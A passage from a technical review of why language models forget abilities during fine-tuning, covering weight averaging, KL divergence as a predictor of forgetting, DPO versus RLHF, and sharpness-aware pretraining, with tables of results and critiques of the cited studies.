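| Reinforcement learning 1 and 2 | 72.5, 80.1 | 63.0 |
| Reinforcement learning 1 and 3 | 72.5, 77.6 | 63.3 |
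| Reinforcement learning 2 and 3 | 80.1, 77.6 | 60.8 |
| SFT 1 and 2 | 71.5, 45.5 | 71.9 |

The averages of the reinforcement-learning models even scored below the original model's 71.5%. If this is right, GRPO and similar methods can produce models separated by a substantial barrier. Wu and colleagues found that the updates were nearly perpendicular, and argue that each run learned its own fragile shortcut.

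Perpendicularity alone doesn't explain the collapse, since Hoy and colleagues' updates were perpendicular too. Averaging two perpendicular updates of equal length also gives a model only 71% as far from the original as either updated model. It would be surprising, though not impossible, for the averaged model to be less accurate than the original.

Some of the scores may reflect the format of answers rather than ability. In another part of the study, a coding model got 57.3% on MATH but only 4.8% on GSM8K, which is much easier. Averaging also gave the same two scores for two different pairs of smaller models, which looks like a copying error. The apparent gain from averaging the SFT models comes mostly from MATH, where one of them had fallen far below the original model and the average returned to the original's level. The result is still a reason not to assume that any two models with a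 common ancestor will average well. Settling the matter would require training SFT and reinforcement-learning models on the same problems, stopping them at the same distance and checking their answers by hand along the line.

### Behaviour can switch on a line without a barrier

Yang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation*, followed the line between two versions of Qwen3-4B. The Instruct version answers directly, while the Thinking version first writes out a long chain of reasoning. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks:

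| Position on the line | Accuracy | Length compared with Thinking | Answers with visible thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Instruct) | 78.4 | 37.5% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 81.0 | 36% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 85.3 | 53% | 64% |
| 0.7 | 89.9 | 73% | 100% |
| 1 (Thinking) | 88.2 | 100% | 100% |

Accuracy never falls more than 0.4 points below a straight line between the accuracies of the two endpoints, so there is practically no barrier. But the share of answers with visible thinking jumps from 0% to 100% between interpolation coefficients of 0.3 and 0.7, a change that measuring accuracy alone would miss.

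The researchers infer that the two models share a basin because the cosine similarity of their weights is above 0.99 in every layer. This is weak evidence because the cosine compares the complete weights rather than the updates, so it is still 0.99 after a perpendicular change of 14% of the weights' length. Wang's Llama-3.2-1B also had a cosine of about 0.99 with its pretrained weights, yet the loss rose sharply on the way back to them. The accuracy along the line between the two models is much better evidence that they share a basin.

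They also interpolated between Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the reasoning model that DeepSeek made from it. These two models are much farther apart than the basin radius that Chen and colleagues had estimated from noise. Even so, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose steadily along the line, from 34.6% to 52.0%, 57.6%, 66.2% and 67.3%. Although the average showed no barrier, there was one on AIME24, where the midpoint scored only 20.0%, compared with an average of 31.7% for the two endpoints.

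When there is no barrier on the line between two models, the models along it do not break down on the chosen measure, so developers can average models or partly reverse an update without losing the measured ability. The two models may still behave differently, and other behaviour, such as refusals, could change between them as abruptly as visible thinking does. On the line from Llama-2-7B-chat to its much less safe pretrained version, refusals stayed level near the chat model, so they must change further along. A developer who averages a safety-trained model with another one needs to test refusals at the exact mixture they plan to release.

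## Change in a model's outputs as a predictor of forgetting

The length of an update predicts forgetting poorly, because a step that does no harm in one direction can do severe damage in another. KL divergence avoids this problem by measuring how much the model's outputs have changed. It predicts forgetting almost perfectly in a small image classifier, but much less accurately in language models. DPO restricts this divergence far less than RLHF does.

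### Why KL divergence depends on direction

Suppose a small update Δ moves a model's weights from θ to θ + Δ. The KL divergence between the old and new models is the average of log π_θ(y) − log π_θ+Δ(y) over answers y drawn from the old model. Expanding the second logarithm around θ gives

KL ≈ −Δ · (average of ∇log π(y)) − ½ Δᵀ (average of ∇²log π(y)) Δ.

The first average is zero. The probabilities of all possible answers always add up to one, so their gradients add up to zero, and this sum equals the average of ∇log π(y). By the same reasoning, the second average is −F, where F is the Fisher matrix. What remains is

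KL ≈ ½ ΔᵀFΔ.

A KL penalty therefore penalizes movement most in the directions to which the outputs are most sensitive. If g is the gradient of the reward and β is the strength of the penalty, the best small step is F⁻¹g/β. For example, if two directions have sensitivities of 400 and 4, the reward slope is 0.1 in each, and β = 0.1, the best step is 0.0025 in the more sensitive direction and 0.25 in the other. A penalty on the squared update norm would make the two steps equal.

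F also depends on the prompts. Developers usually measure KL on prompts from the new task, but damage to an old ability depends on how outputs change on the old task's prompts. Suppose a direction has a sensitivity of zero on the new prompts and 1,000 on the old ones. A step of 0.1 in that direction adds nothing to the penalty but changes outputs on the old prompts by about 5 nats. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) bounds forgetting by the KL divergence on the old task, and warns that a penalty on the current task can prevent forgetting only if the new data are close enough to the old.

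Even when KL divergence is measured on the prompts used for scoring, it bounds forgetting only loosely. For a score between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the drop in the average score to √(KL/2). If the divergence is 0.02 nats per answer, the average score can fall by at most 10 percentage points. For a 500-token answer, that divergence averages only 0.00004 nats per token.

### RL's Razor

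Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that divergence on the new task does predict forgetting in practice. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use, with either SFT or GRPO. The GRPO runs used a right-or-wrong reward and no KL penalty. They trained dozens of versions with different settings, then compared the best trade-offs each method achieved between performance on the new task and performance on six older benchmarks.

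GRPO improved performance on the new task with almost no loss elsewhere, while models trained with SFT lost more of their old abilities the better they learned the new task. On chemistry, the trade-off under SFT was no better in larger models, with 7 and 14 billion weights. Larger models have wider basins under random noise, but that did not protect them from forgetting here.

To look for the cause, Shenfeld and colleagues turned to a network with only about half a million weights. It first learned to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, from 500 images of each. They then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even label for an even digit, and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing. Each method produced about 500 versions of the network, including checkpoints from the middle of training. The table shows how much of the variation in forgetting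 a quadratic curve could explain:

| Predictor | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(fine-tuned ‖ original) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher matrix | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations, Euclidean length | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

In the language models, the R² for KL divergence was 0.71. Lambert quotes the 0.96 without mentioning that it comes from the digit classifier.

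The Fisher-weighted distance predicted forgetting surprisingly badly. Shenfeld and colleagues estimated F on the old task, so if the quadratic formula held, this distance should have closely followed the change in the network's outputs on clothing. The updates may have been too large for the formula to be accurate. Researchers also commonly keep only the diagonal of F, which ignores how weights act together.

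### Why on-policy training might change outputs less

Suppose the original network, when shown an even digit, answers "0" with probability 30%, "2" and "4" with 10% each, and an odd digit with 50%. The smallest change that makes it always right is to drop the odd answers and rescale the rest to 60%, 20% and 20%. The new distribution's KL divergence from the original is log(1/0.5), or 0.69 nats. A network that always answers "0" is just as accurate but has a divergence of 1.20 nats, and one that always answers "4" has a divergence of 2.30 nats.

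Reinforcement learning with a right-or-wrong reward moves the model toward the rescaled distribution, because it samples the model's own answers and makes the correct ones more likely. SFT moves the model toward whatever distribution its example answers came from, which may be far from the starting model's. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, for certain idealized families of models, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct model with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. They acknowledge that neural networks don't generally form such a family. No model in these families can give wrong answers a probability of exactly zero, so the result can hold only as a limit.

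In the digit experiment, SFT on labels drawn from the rescaled distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. This supports the view that reinforcement learning limits forgetting only through the distribution it learns.

GRPO trains on answers written by the current model (on-policy answers) and also learns from wrong answers, so the researchers tested these two features separately on the chemistry task. A simpler method that trained only on the current model's correct answers behaved much like GRPO. SimPO, a preference loss that compares correct and incorrect answers written by other models, changed the outputs about as much as SFT did and caused about as much forgetting. Training on on-policy answers therefore seems to matter more than learning from wrong ones.

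The SimPO result is a warning about preference training on fixed datasets, but it may not apply to ordinary DPO. SimPO has no reference policy, and its learning rates here were at least 20 times the rate Nikolich and colleagues used for DPO.

### Retaining by Doing

Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, found a much weaker link between KL divergence and forgetting. They trained Llama and Qwen models on instruction following, general knowledge or the Countdown puzzle, and tested them on the other tasks, competition mathematics and two sets of safety questions. One version of SFT used correct answers from the model itself, all written before training, and another used answers from a larger Llama model. Each cell below gives the average drop on the other tasks in percentage points, then KL(original ‖ fine-tuned):

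| Model | New task | SFT, own answers | SFT, larger model's answers | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Instructions | 6.9 / 52.4 | 26.2 / 61.1 | 1.6 / 2.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Knowledge | 34.6 / 39.3 | 28.9 / 48.4 | 0.3 / 4.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Countdown | 25.3 / 796.7 | 24.2 / 1,254.7 | −0.6 / 70.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Instructions | 3.0 / 25.0 | 6.2 / 47.8 | 0.6 / 1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Knowledge | 14.0 / 3.0 | 11.9 / 9.2 | 0.5 / 0.4 |
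| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Countdown | 19.5 / 896.1 | 29.5 / 846.6 | 0.9 / 34.9 |

GRPO had the smallest drop and the smallest divergence in every case. But between the two versions of SFT, the one with the smaller divergence forgot more in four of the six cases. Divergence also failed to predict forgetting across tasks. Qwen lost 14.0 points after SFT on general knowledge, with a divergence of 3.0, but only 0.9 points after GRPO on Countdown, with a divergence of 34.9.

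The correlation over these 18 runs is 0.52, so a straight line explains about 27% of the variation. The rank correlation is also only 0.54, so a few enormous Countdown values don't explain the weak fit. The divergences are so large that they are probably summed over all the tokens of an answer, which would inflate them for tasks with long answers.

Measuring KL per token also leaves it unclear whether divergence predicts forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) measured it for Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On one dataset, more divergence came with more forgetting of instruction following and mathematics, but on another the correlation was often negative. Both results are uncertain because each correlation was computed from only six models.

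Chen, Razin and colleagues conclude that on-policy data are the main reason models forget less with reinforcement learning than with SFT. Models trained with GRPO forgot about as little without its KL penalty as with it, except when Llama models learned instruction following. Models also forgot little with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm that doesn't compare answers with one another. Even SFT caused little or no extra forgetting if the model wrote new training answers at the start of each pass through the data.

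The SFT runs on the model's own answers are hard to reconcile with *RL's Razor*. Correct answers drawn from the original model follow exactly the rescaled distribution that best protected the digit classifier, yet Llama-3.2-1B lost 34.6 points when trained on such answers. Its divergence after training was 39.3, so it evidently did not stay close to that distribution. The researchers drew only five answers per question and trained on the correct ones twice, so the model may have learned those particular answers instead of the distribution behind them. A lower learning rate reduced the forgetting, but the model also learned less of the new task.

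An example with bell curves illustrates the difference between SFT and KL-penalized reinforcement learning. SFT minimizes KL(target ‖ model), which penalizes a model for missing any part of the target. KL-penalized reinforcement learning minimizes KL(model ‖ target), which penalizes it for putting probability where the target has little. When the model was a single bell curve that had to move to a new task, SFT lost 0.64 of its overlap with the old task and reinforcement learning lost 0.70. When the model had separate curves for the old and new tasks, SFT lost 0.12 and reinforcement learning almost nothing, unless the new task was very far from where the model began.

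*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves a similar result, that the disturbance to a well-separated old curve is exponentially small. But its reinforcement-learning target explicitly includes the old behaviour, so the theorem assumes some of the protection it is meant to explain.

Other studies look for causes of forgetting that a single divergence would miss. *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) shows that, in a simple linear model, correct examples can cause forgetting if they also teach a style, because fitting the style shifts the boundary between older answers. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) compared attention heads in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and found that SFT disrupted more of the model's original circuits than reinforcement learning did.

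### The RLHF objective and the DPO loss

Nearly all of these experiments used checkable answers. In preference training, a KL term is part of the objective from the beginning, since RLHF maximizes the average reward minus β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, the best possible policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. With β = 0.1, a reward advantage of 0.2 makes an answer e², or about 7.4, times as likely relative to its rival as it was under the reference policy.

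DPO turns this formula around. Solving it for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of comparisons, assumes that people prefer answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The term β log Z(x) is the same for both answers, so it cancels. Write a_w and a_l for the log-ratios log(π/π_ref) of the preferred and rejected answers. The DPO loss on one pair is then

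−log σ( β (a_w − a_l) ).

### What the DPO loss leaves free

The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. With β = 0.1, log-ratios of +10 and −10 give a loss of 0.127. Log-ratios of −5 and −25 give the same loss, even though the preferred answer is then about 150 times less likely than under the reference policy.

Any probability the pair loses must go to other answers, and the DPO loss on the pair does not depend on which ones. Suppose the reference policy gives the preferred and rejected answers 10% each and an off-topic answer 0.1%. One trained model moves the pair to 16% and 4% and changes nothing else. Another moves the pair to 0.04% and 0.01% and gives the off-topic answer 99.95%. Both models have the same DPO loss, but their KL divergences from the reference policy are 0.04 and 6.9 nats, so RLHF's KL penalty would be about 180 times as large for the second model.

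*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) generalizes this. If a policy minimizes the DPO loss, so does any policy made by multiplying its probabilities for all the answers in the data by a common factor and distributing the remaining probability among the other answers in any way. β therefore sets the KL divergence of the DPO solution only if the data cover every answer the reference policy might give, a condition Lambert omits when he makes this claim about β.

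Limited data therefore leave the loss flat in most directions. With 100,000 pairs, each giving one difference between log-ratios, at least 99.998% of the independent directions in a model with 7 billion weights leave all of these differences unchanged to first order. RLHF also trains on a limited set of prompts, but it keeps sampling new answers, so if the model drifts toward strange answers to those prompts, they will start to appear in the samples and be penalized.

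The loss also flattens as training succeeds. Its gradient on a pair is proportional to σ(−β(a_w − a_l)), which is 0.5 at the start and 0.12 once a_w − a_l reaches 20. This slows training but doesn't pull the model back toward the reference policy.

This kind of drift does occur in preference training. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for cases where preferred answers lose probability while the preference loss keeps falling. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found large drops in the probability of both preferred and rejected answers, on test data as well as training data. When Kim and colleagues took one training step on a single pair, the preferred answer became more likely, but after a step on many pairs at once, many preferred answers became less likely. They attribute this partly to similarities in meaning, which let an update for one answer affect others.

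Displacement can be harmless, such as when the lost probability moves to equally good answers. But *Unintentional Unalignment* found that when the preferred and rejected answers were similar in meaning, the tokens that gained the most probability were often opposite in meaning to the preferred one. A common remedy is to add a term to the loss that rewards a high absolute probability for the preferred answer.

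Moving the weights along a flat direction of the preference loss leaves that loss unchanged, but may sharply change the model's refusals or arithmetic. Flatness in the DPO loss can even make forgetting more likely, since the loss does not penalize movement in these directions.

RLHF's KL penalty is also incomplete, because it penalizes changes in the model's outputs only on the prompts used in training. Lambert recounts that OpenAI added ordinary pretraining text to the RLHF training of InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, to reverse drops in its scores on public language benchmarks. The penalty was evidently not enough to prevent those drops.

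### When DPO and RLHF give different models

With unlimited data that cover all answers, DPO and RLHF have the same ideal policy, π*. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this equivalence fails if the reference policy favours rejected answers too strongly. Suppose the reference policy's log-probability for the preferred answer is 30 below that for the rejected one. With β = 0.1 and a reward difference of 2, the ideal RLHF policy narrows this gap to 10, so it still favours the rejected answer. DPO's loss at the same point is only 0.127, so training can look successful despite the wrong preference.

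This is a useful warning against judging a model by its DPO loss, but the two methods still have the same ideal solution. The formula for π* holds whichever answer the policy favours, and Kim and colleagues derive the shared optimum without any condition on the reference policy. Both methods fall short here because β keeps them close to a bad starting point. Yang and colleagues also say DPO's gradient is small when the reference policy is badly wrong. At the start of training, however, the factor σ(−β(a_w − a_l)) is 0.5 for every reference policy, and it shrinks only as the gap closes.

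DPO and RLHF differ when models or data are limited. According to *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025), DPO can find the best policy when the reward model is too simple to represent people's preferences, while RLHF may not. RLHF can need much less data when only a few features determine the reward. If 10 of 10,000 features matter, then, ignoring constants, DPO's error shrinks no faster than 10,000/n for n comparisons, while the reward model's error can shrink roughly as 92/n. These results concern how well the policy satisfies preferences and don't show how much else it forgets.

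### Measured forgetting after DPO

The broadest measurements suggest that DPO causes little forgetting. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) measured changes in knowledge, reasoning, refusals, style, tool use and other behaviour in seven instruction-tuned models, with 4 to 80 billion weights, after further training on legal or medical data. SFT worsened the measures by an average of 12.7% and DPO by 2.4%. With the same amount of data, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size as SFT, DPO still worsened them by an average of only 2.7%.

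DPO usually moves the weights very little, largely because its learning rate is low, so the matched run is important. In that run, the loss function, or the kind of data it needs, seems to have had a separate effect. But the training settings include an "RPO" weight of 0.2, which probably refers to an added term that raises the likelihood of preferred answers. That term would counteract likelihood displacement, so the results may make plain DPO look better than it is.

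The average also mixes very different changes. After SFT on legal data, Gemma's answers became 39% less verbose, which counts as forgetting although some users might welcome it. DPO's average is small, but robustness across languages fell by about 9% in some models, and Llama models became 7.1% worse at refusing unsafe requests.

DPO sometimes reversed damage from SFT. In Llama models, SFT lowered instruction following by 13.5%, and DPO applied afterwards reduced that drop to 1.7%. A second update can thus bring behaviour back toward the original even when it uses preference data rather than the original model's answers.

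Thede and colleagues also tried GRPO on the medium-sized models with legal data. On average, it caused about as much forgetting as DPO, though some models lost more of their ability to follow formats and other instructions precisely. This conflicts with the rule that on-policy training causes less forgetting than training on fixed data. In Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments, SimPO caused about as much forgetting as SFT, so the reference policy, the added likelihood term or the learning rate may explain the different result. To separate these explanations, researchers could train copies of one SFT model with DPO, with and without the added term, and with RLHF on the same preferences, then compare forgetting and KL divergence at equal reward.

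## Training experiments that try to widen the stable region

Developers can reduce forgetting by making shorter or better-aimed updates, or try to build a model that tolerates updates better. Several groups have pretrained small language models to end up in flatter parts of the loss landscape, and these models usually forget less during supervised fine-tuning. But tolerance of random noise poorly predicts which model will forget least. There is also little evidence so far on preference training.

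### Longer pretraining can make a model more fragile

In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) found that more pretraining made OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, less sturdy. (Jacob Springer, who led this study, is not the Springer of the paper on alignment collapse.) They took checkpoints from a single pretraining run and fine-tuned each on Anthropic-HH, a set of conversations collected for preference training but used here for ordinary SFT.

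Before fine-tuning, the checkpoints kept improving with more pretraining. After fine-tuning, the checkpoint trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse on a test of instruction following than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and about 2% worse on science questions. Overall, it did no better than a checkpoint trained on 1.5 trillion tokens.

Developers usually lower the learning rate during pretraining, so the later OLMo checkpoints also had lower learning rates. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models and lowered the learning rate to zero in every run. The models had 15 to 90 million weights and were trained on 4 to 128 billion tokens. They then added noise of the same size to each finished model. The more text a model had seen, the more the noise damaged its predictions on web text. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate showed the same trend.

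Longer pretraining therefore lowers a model's loss but can increase the damage from fine-tuning. Suppose that doubling the data lowers the loss by 0.05 nats but raises the damage from a particular fine-tuning run from 0.10 to 0.20 nats. The fine-tuned model is then 0.05 nats worse than it would have been with half the data. Springer and colleagues call this "catastrophic overtraining". A lower fine-tuning learning rate can delay it, but the model may then learn less. Even when they chose the best learning rate for each new task, longer pretraining eventually made the fine-tuned model worse at predicting web text for four of the six tasks.

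They also derived the effect in a simple linear network that learns features one at a time, from the strongest to the weakest. In the idealized case, learning a feature of strength σ changes the loss under noise by

(2dγ² − σ) σ,

where d is the width of the network and γ is the standard deviation of the noise. If 2dγ² is 0.5, learning a feature of strength 2 lowers the loss by 3, but learning one of strength 0.2 raises it by 0.06. Late in training only weak features are left, and each adds more sensitivity than it is worth.

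The effect did not appear in an OLMo model with 7 billion weights, even after 3 trillion tokens. Larger models may not show the effect at all, or this one may have had too little training for its size. It had seen only about 430 tokens per weight, compared with roughly 3,000 for the smaller model.

### Why other experiments found the region widening

Chen and colleagues saw the stable region of their 127-million-weight model widen throughout pretraining. They suggest that it might be useful to continue training after the loss stops improving, because the model would keep becoming more robust.

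Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-training?*, help explain the conflict. They pretrained models with 93 and 170 million weights and found two phases. Early on, the largest curvatures fell sharply from very high values, and the loss along a random line became flatter. Later, the shape of the basin depended on the noise in training, which arises because each step estimates the gradient from a batch of text. The strength of this noise, τ, is proportional to the learning rate divided by the batch size. Small batches led to wider basins, and large batches led to deeper ones with a lower loss.

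In their theory, training favours the basin with the lowest value of

F = L + (τ/2) log det H,

where L is the loss at the bottom and log det H is the sum of the logarithms of the principal curvatures. Suppose that basin B has a loss 0.05 higher than basin A but is flatter, so that its log det H is lower by 10. Training then favours B if τ is above 0.01 and A if τ is below it. Lowering the learning rate reduces τ and should push training toward deeper, narrower basins. Zhou and colleagues found that dividing the learning rate by 16 had almost the same effect on the loss as multiplying the batch size by 16, although this doesn't show that the basins were equally wide.

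A low learning rate also makes steeper valleys stable. In a valley with curvature c, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the floor by 1 − ηc. With c = 100 and η = 0.015, this factor is −0.5, so the weights jump across the floor but land half as far away each time. With η = 0.03 the factor is −2, and they move further away at every step. Training can therefore settle only where the curvature is below about 2/η. (Adam rescales the step for each weight, so the limit applies to a rescaled curvature.) *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) attributes overtraining to the falling learning rate during pretraining, which lets the model enter sharper regions where fine-tuning does more damage.

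Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, also found that longer pretraining made models more sensitive. The four sets of experiments with small models compare as follows:

| Study | Weights | Tokens per weight | Learning rate | Effect of longer training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 127 million | Up to about 160 | Default of a public program | Wider region |
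| Zhou and colleagues | 93 and 170 million | 50 to 1,000 | Constant after warm-up | Wider at first, then depends on batch size |
| Springer and colleagues | 30 million (main runs) | About 130 to 4,300 | Falls to zero | More sensitive |
| Watts and colleagues | 60 million | 200 to 3,200 | Falls along a cosine curve | More sensitive |

The learning-rate schedule fits this pattern well. Chen and colleagues used the settings of nanoGPT, a public training program that lowers the learning rate over 600,000 steps by default. If they left that setting unchanged, their run of about 40,000 steps ended with the learning rate still near its peak.

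The schedule may not be the whole explanation, because the amount of training differs too. Chen and colleagues stopped at about the point where the shortest main run by Springer and colleagues ended. Springer and colleagues finished all their runs at a learning rate of zero, so the final rate cannot explain why the longer ones were more fragile. But the longer runs spent more steps at low rates, which may have given them more time to move into sharp regions.

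A difference in measurement seems less likely to explain the conflict. If the weights grow during pretraining, noise of a fixed size becomes smaller relative to them, and the region looks wider. This might have contributed to the widening Chen and colleagues saw. But Springer and colleagues also used fixed-size noise, and their models still became more sensitive.

### Choosing learning rates to reduce forgetting

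If low learning rates make a model fragile, keeping the rate high for longer should make it less fragile. Watts and colleagues tested this on models with 60 million weights, pretrained on 192 billion tokens. They fine-tuned each model on computer code at many learning rates. To measure forgetting, they compared loss on the original web text between models with equal loss on the code. Forgetting decreased steadily as the peak pretraining learning rate rose, up to the highest rate they tried, ten times the best rate for pretraining alone. Forgetting was lowest when the learning rate fell only during the last 5% of training, although lowering it over the last 20% gave the best pretrained model.

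*Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yano, Kiyono and colleagues, 2026) found the same trade-off in models with 1 and 8 billion weights. Models whose learning rate never fell could be worse after pretraining, but they were in flatter regions and did better after SFT. Developers who choose a learning rate schedule by the quality of the pretrained model may therefore end up with a worse chat model.

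The learning rate during fine-tuning matters too. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about a billion weights on Anthropic-HH, again by SFT. Among versions with the same loss on the new data, those trained at higher learning rates had lost more general ability, and their internal states had rotated further from the original model's.

Their explanation is that long steps are inefficient. Along a single training step, the internal state rotates in proportion to the distance moved, but each additional unit of distance lowers the loss by less. Suppose a step of length s rotates the state by s and lowers the loss by s − s²/2. A step of 0.1 then causes about 1.05 units of rotation for each unit of reduction in the loss, and a step of 1 causes 2. Many short steps can therefore reach the same loss with less change to the rest of the model.

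This may be one reason why DPO, which usually runs at a low learning rate, causes little forgetting. It can't be the only reason, because Thede and colleagues found much less forgetting with DPO than with SFT at the same learning rate.

### Computing gradients at perturbed weights

One can also look for flat regions deliberately. Chen and colleagues designed an optimizer for this, which they call GO:

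1. Add fresh Gaussian noise to the weights for each example in the batch.
2. Calculate the gradient of the loss at the noisy weights.
3. Apply that gradient to the original weights, without the noise.

Training at noisy weights minimizes the average loss over nearby models. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and its loss is 2 + 50a²e⁻ᵇ. This loss forms a valley whose floor is the line a = 0. The loss is 2 everywhere on the floor, so the ordinary gradient there is zero, but the valley gets wider as b grows. If noise with standard deviation 0.1 is added to each weight, the average loss on the floor is about 2 + 0.5e⁻ᵇ, which falls from 2.5 at b = 0 to 2.18 at b = 1. Training with this noise therefore moves the model along the floor toward larger b, where the valley is wider.

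Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM) is an older method that looks for the worst nearby model instead of the average one. It tries to minimize

max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + ε),

where ρ sets how far away the nearby model may be. Finding the true maximum would take too long, so SAM moves the weights a distance ρ along the gradient, calculates a second gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. The second gradient roughly doubles the cost of training, whereas GO needs only one.

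Chen and colleagues pretrained two copies of their 127-million-weight model for 300,000 steps, one with GO and one with AdamW, the standard optimizer. They used noise of 0.01 on every weight. They then fine-tuned both copies on Alpaca with an ordinary optimizer. The table gives the loss on the pretraining text and the accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage:

| Pretraining | Loss before | Loss after | LAMBADA before | LAMBADA after |
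|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 2.94 | 3.49 | 32.4% | 26.8% |
| GO | 2.97 | 3.37 | 32.9% | 28.3% |

The loss rose by 0.40 nats with GO and 0.55 with AdamW, so the increase was about 27% smaller with GO. The GO model also learned Alpaca almost as quickly, so the noise had not made it much harder to fine-tune. On five other benchmarks, the fine-tuned GO model was better on two and worse on three. Neither model had forgotten much on those benchmarks, so they provide little evidence about whether GO protects against forgetting.

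### Does tolerance of noise predict forgetting?

Chen and colleagues claim that the damage done by noise corresponds strictly to the damage done by later fine-tuning. As evidence, they compare six versions of the model, each trained for 40,000 steps. One was trained with AdamW, one with GO, two with SAM at different strengths, and two with continuous dropout at different strengths. Continuous dropout multiplies the model's internal activations by random numbers close to 1 during training.

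Their raw figures contradict the claim. The table below, calculated from those figures, shows how much the loss on the pretraining text rose after random noise of 0.025 (a total length of about 280), and after fine-tuning updates with a length of about 2.3:

| Pretraining | Noise | C4 | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 1.57 | 4.08 | 2.94 | 3.95 |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 0.98 | 4.61 | 3.78 | 4.18 |
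| SAM, ρ = 1 | 0.49 | 1.39 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Dropout, 0.1 | 0.39 | 5.83 | 5.98 | 6.65 |
| Dropout, 0.4 | 0.13 | 3.41 | 1.98 | 3.09 |
| GO | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.45 | 0.60 |

Weak SAM made the model more tolerant of noise than AdamW did, but the model forgot more on all three datasets. Weak dropout reduced the damage from noise to a quarter of AdamW's but led to the most forgetting of any model. Strong dropout gave the greatest tolerance of noise at this level, but the model forgot two to five times as much as the strong SAM model. The rank correlation between damage from noise and damage from fine-tuning is 0.26 for C4 and code and 0.37 for mathematics. With only six models, correlations this low could easily be due to chance.

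The ranking also depends on the length of the update. After updates a quarter as long, the weak SAM model forgot less than the AdamW model on all three datasets. Its loss seems to have been flatter than the AdamW model's near its original weights but steeper further out.

The paper also reports results for Alpaca, but AdamW's losses for Alpaca are almost identical to its losses for noise. The Alpaca series begins 3.05, 3.06, 3.13 and 3.28, the noise series begins 3.05, 3.07, 3.13 and 3.29, and both end at 7.41. This looks like a copying error. If so, Alpaca may have damaged the AdamW model more than the reported loss of 3.13 suggests.

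GO and strong SAM greatly reduced forgetting at a given distance. Strong SAM was slightly better on C4 and code at the update length in the table, and GO was better after longer updates. A developer could reasonably prefer GO because each of its steps takes half as much compute.

Chen and colleagues' assumption that well-chosen fine-tuning data do no more harm than noise fails even for the GO model, which was trained to resist noise. Noise with a length of 394 raised the model's loss by 0.41 nats, while an update from fine-tuning on mathematics, about 175 times shorter, raised it by 0.45. The smoothing theorem does not cover an update of this length, because with noise of this size its guarantees hold only at distances far below 1.

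### SAM in longer pretraining runs

Comparing models after updates of equal length can be misleading, because one model may need a longer update to learn the same task. Watts and colleagues instead compared forgetting at equal loss on the new task. In models with 60 million weights pretrained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the loss on web text by about 0.5 nats after pretraining with AdamW and by 0.1 after pretraining with SAM. They used a ρ of 0.05, even lower than the value that did badly in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Their models had also seen about 20 times as many tokens per weight as Chen and colleagues' models, and SAM's advantage grew with the amount of pretraining in their experiments.

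SAM also learns more slowly, so it might have helped only by acting like a shorter pretraining run. To check this, Watts and colleagues compared checkpoints with the same pretraining loss, and the SAM models still forgot less.

The SAM models also tolerated random noise better, so noise tolerance and resistance to forgetting improved together in these experiments, but the dropout models show that a training method can improve one without the other. Watts and colleagues therefore also measured curvature in the direction of each fine-tuning update. SAM and higher peak learning rates both lowered this curvature. The quadratic formula based on it usually overestimated the true damage and was most accurate when the fine-tuning learning rate was low. Curvature along the update is more relevant to forgetting than the average over all directions, but researchers can calculate it only after choosing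 the data and fine-tuning the model.

They then tried SAM on a larger model. Starting from an OLMo-2-1B checkpoint with 4 trillion tokens of pretraining, they trained on another 50 billion tokens with either the usual optimizer or SAM. The SAM version began slightly behind, with an average of 42.9 on a set of benchmarks compared with 43.2. At equal loss on the new data, however, it lost less of its benchmark performance on three of four fine-tuning datasets:

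| Change to the model | Reduction in forgetting with SAM |
|---|---|
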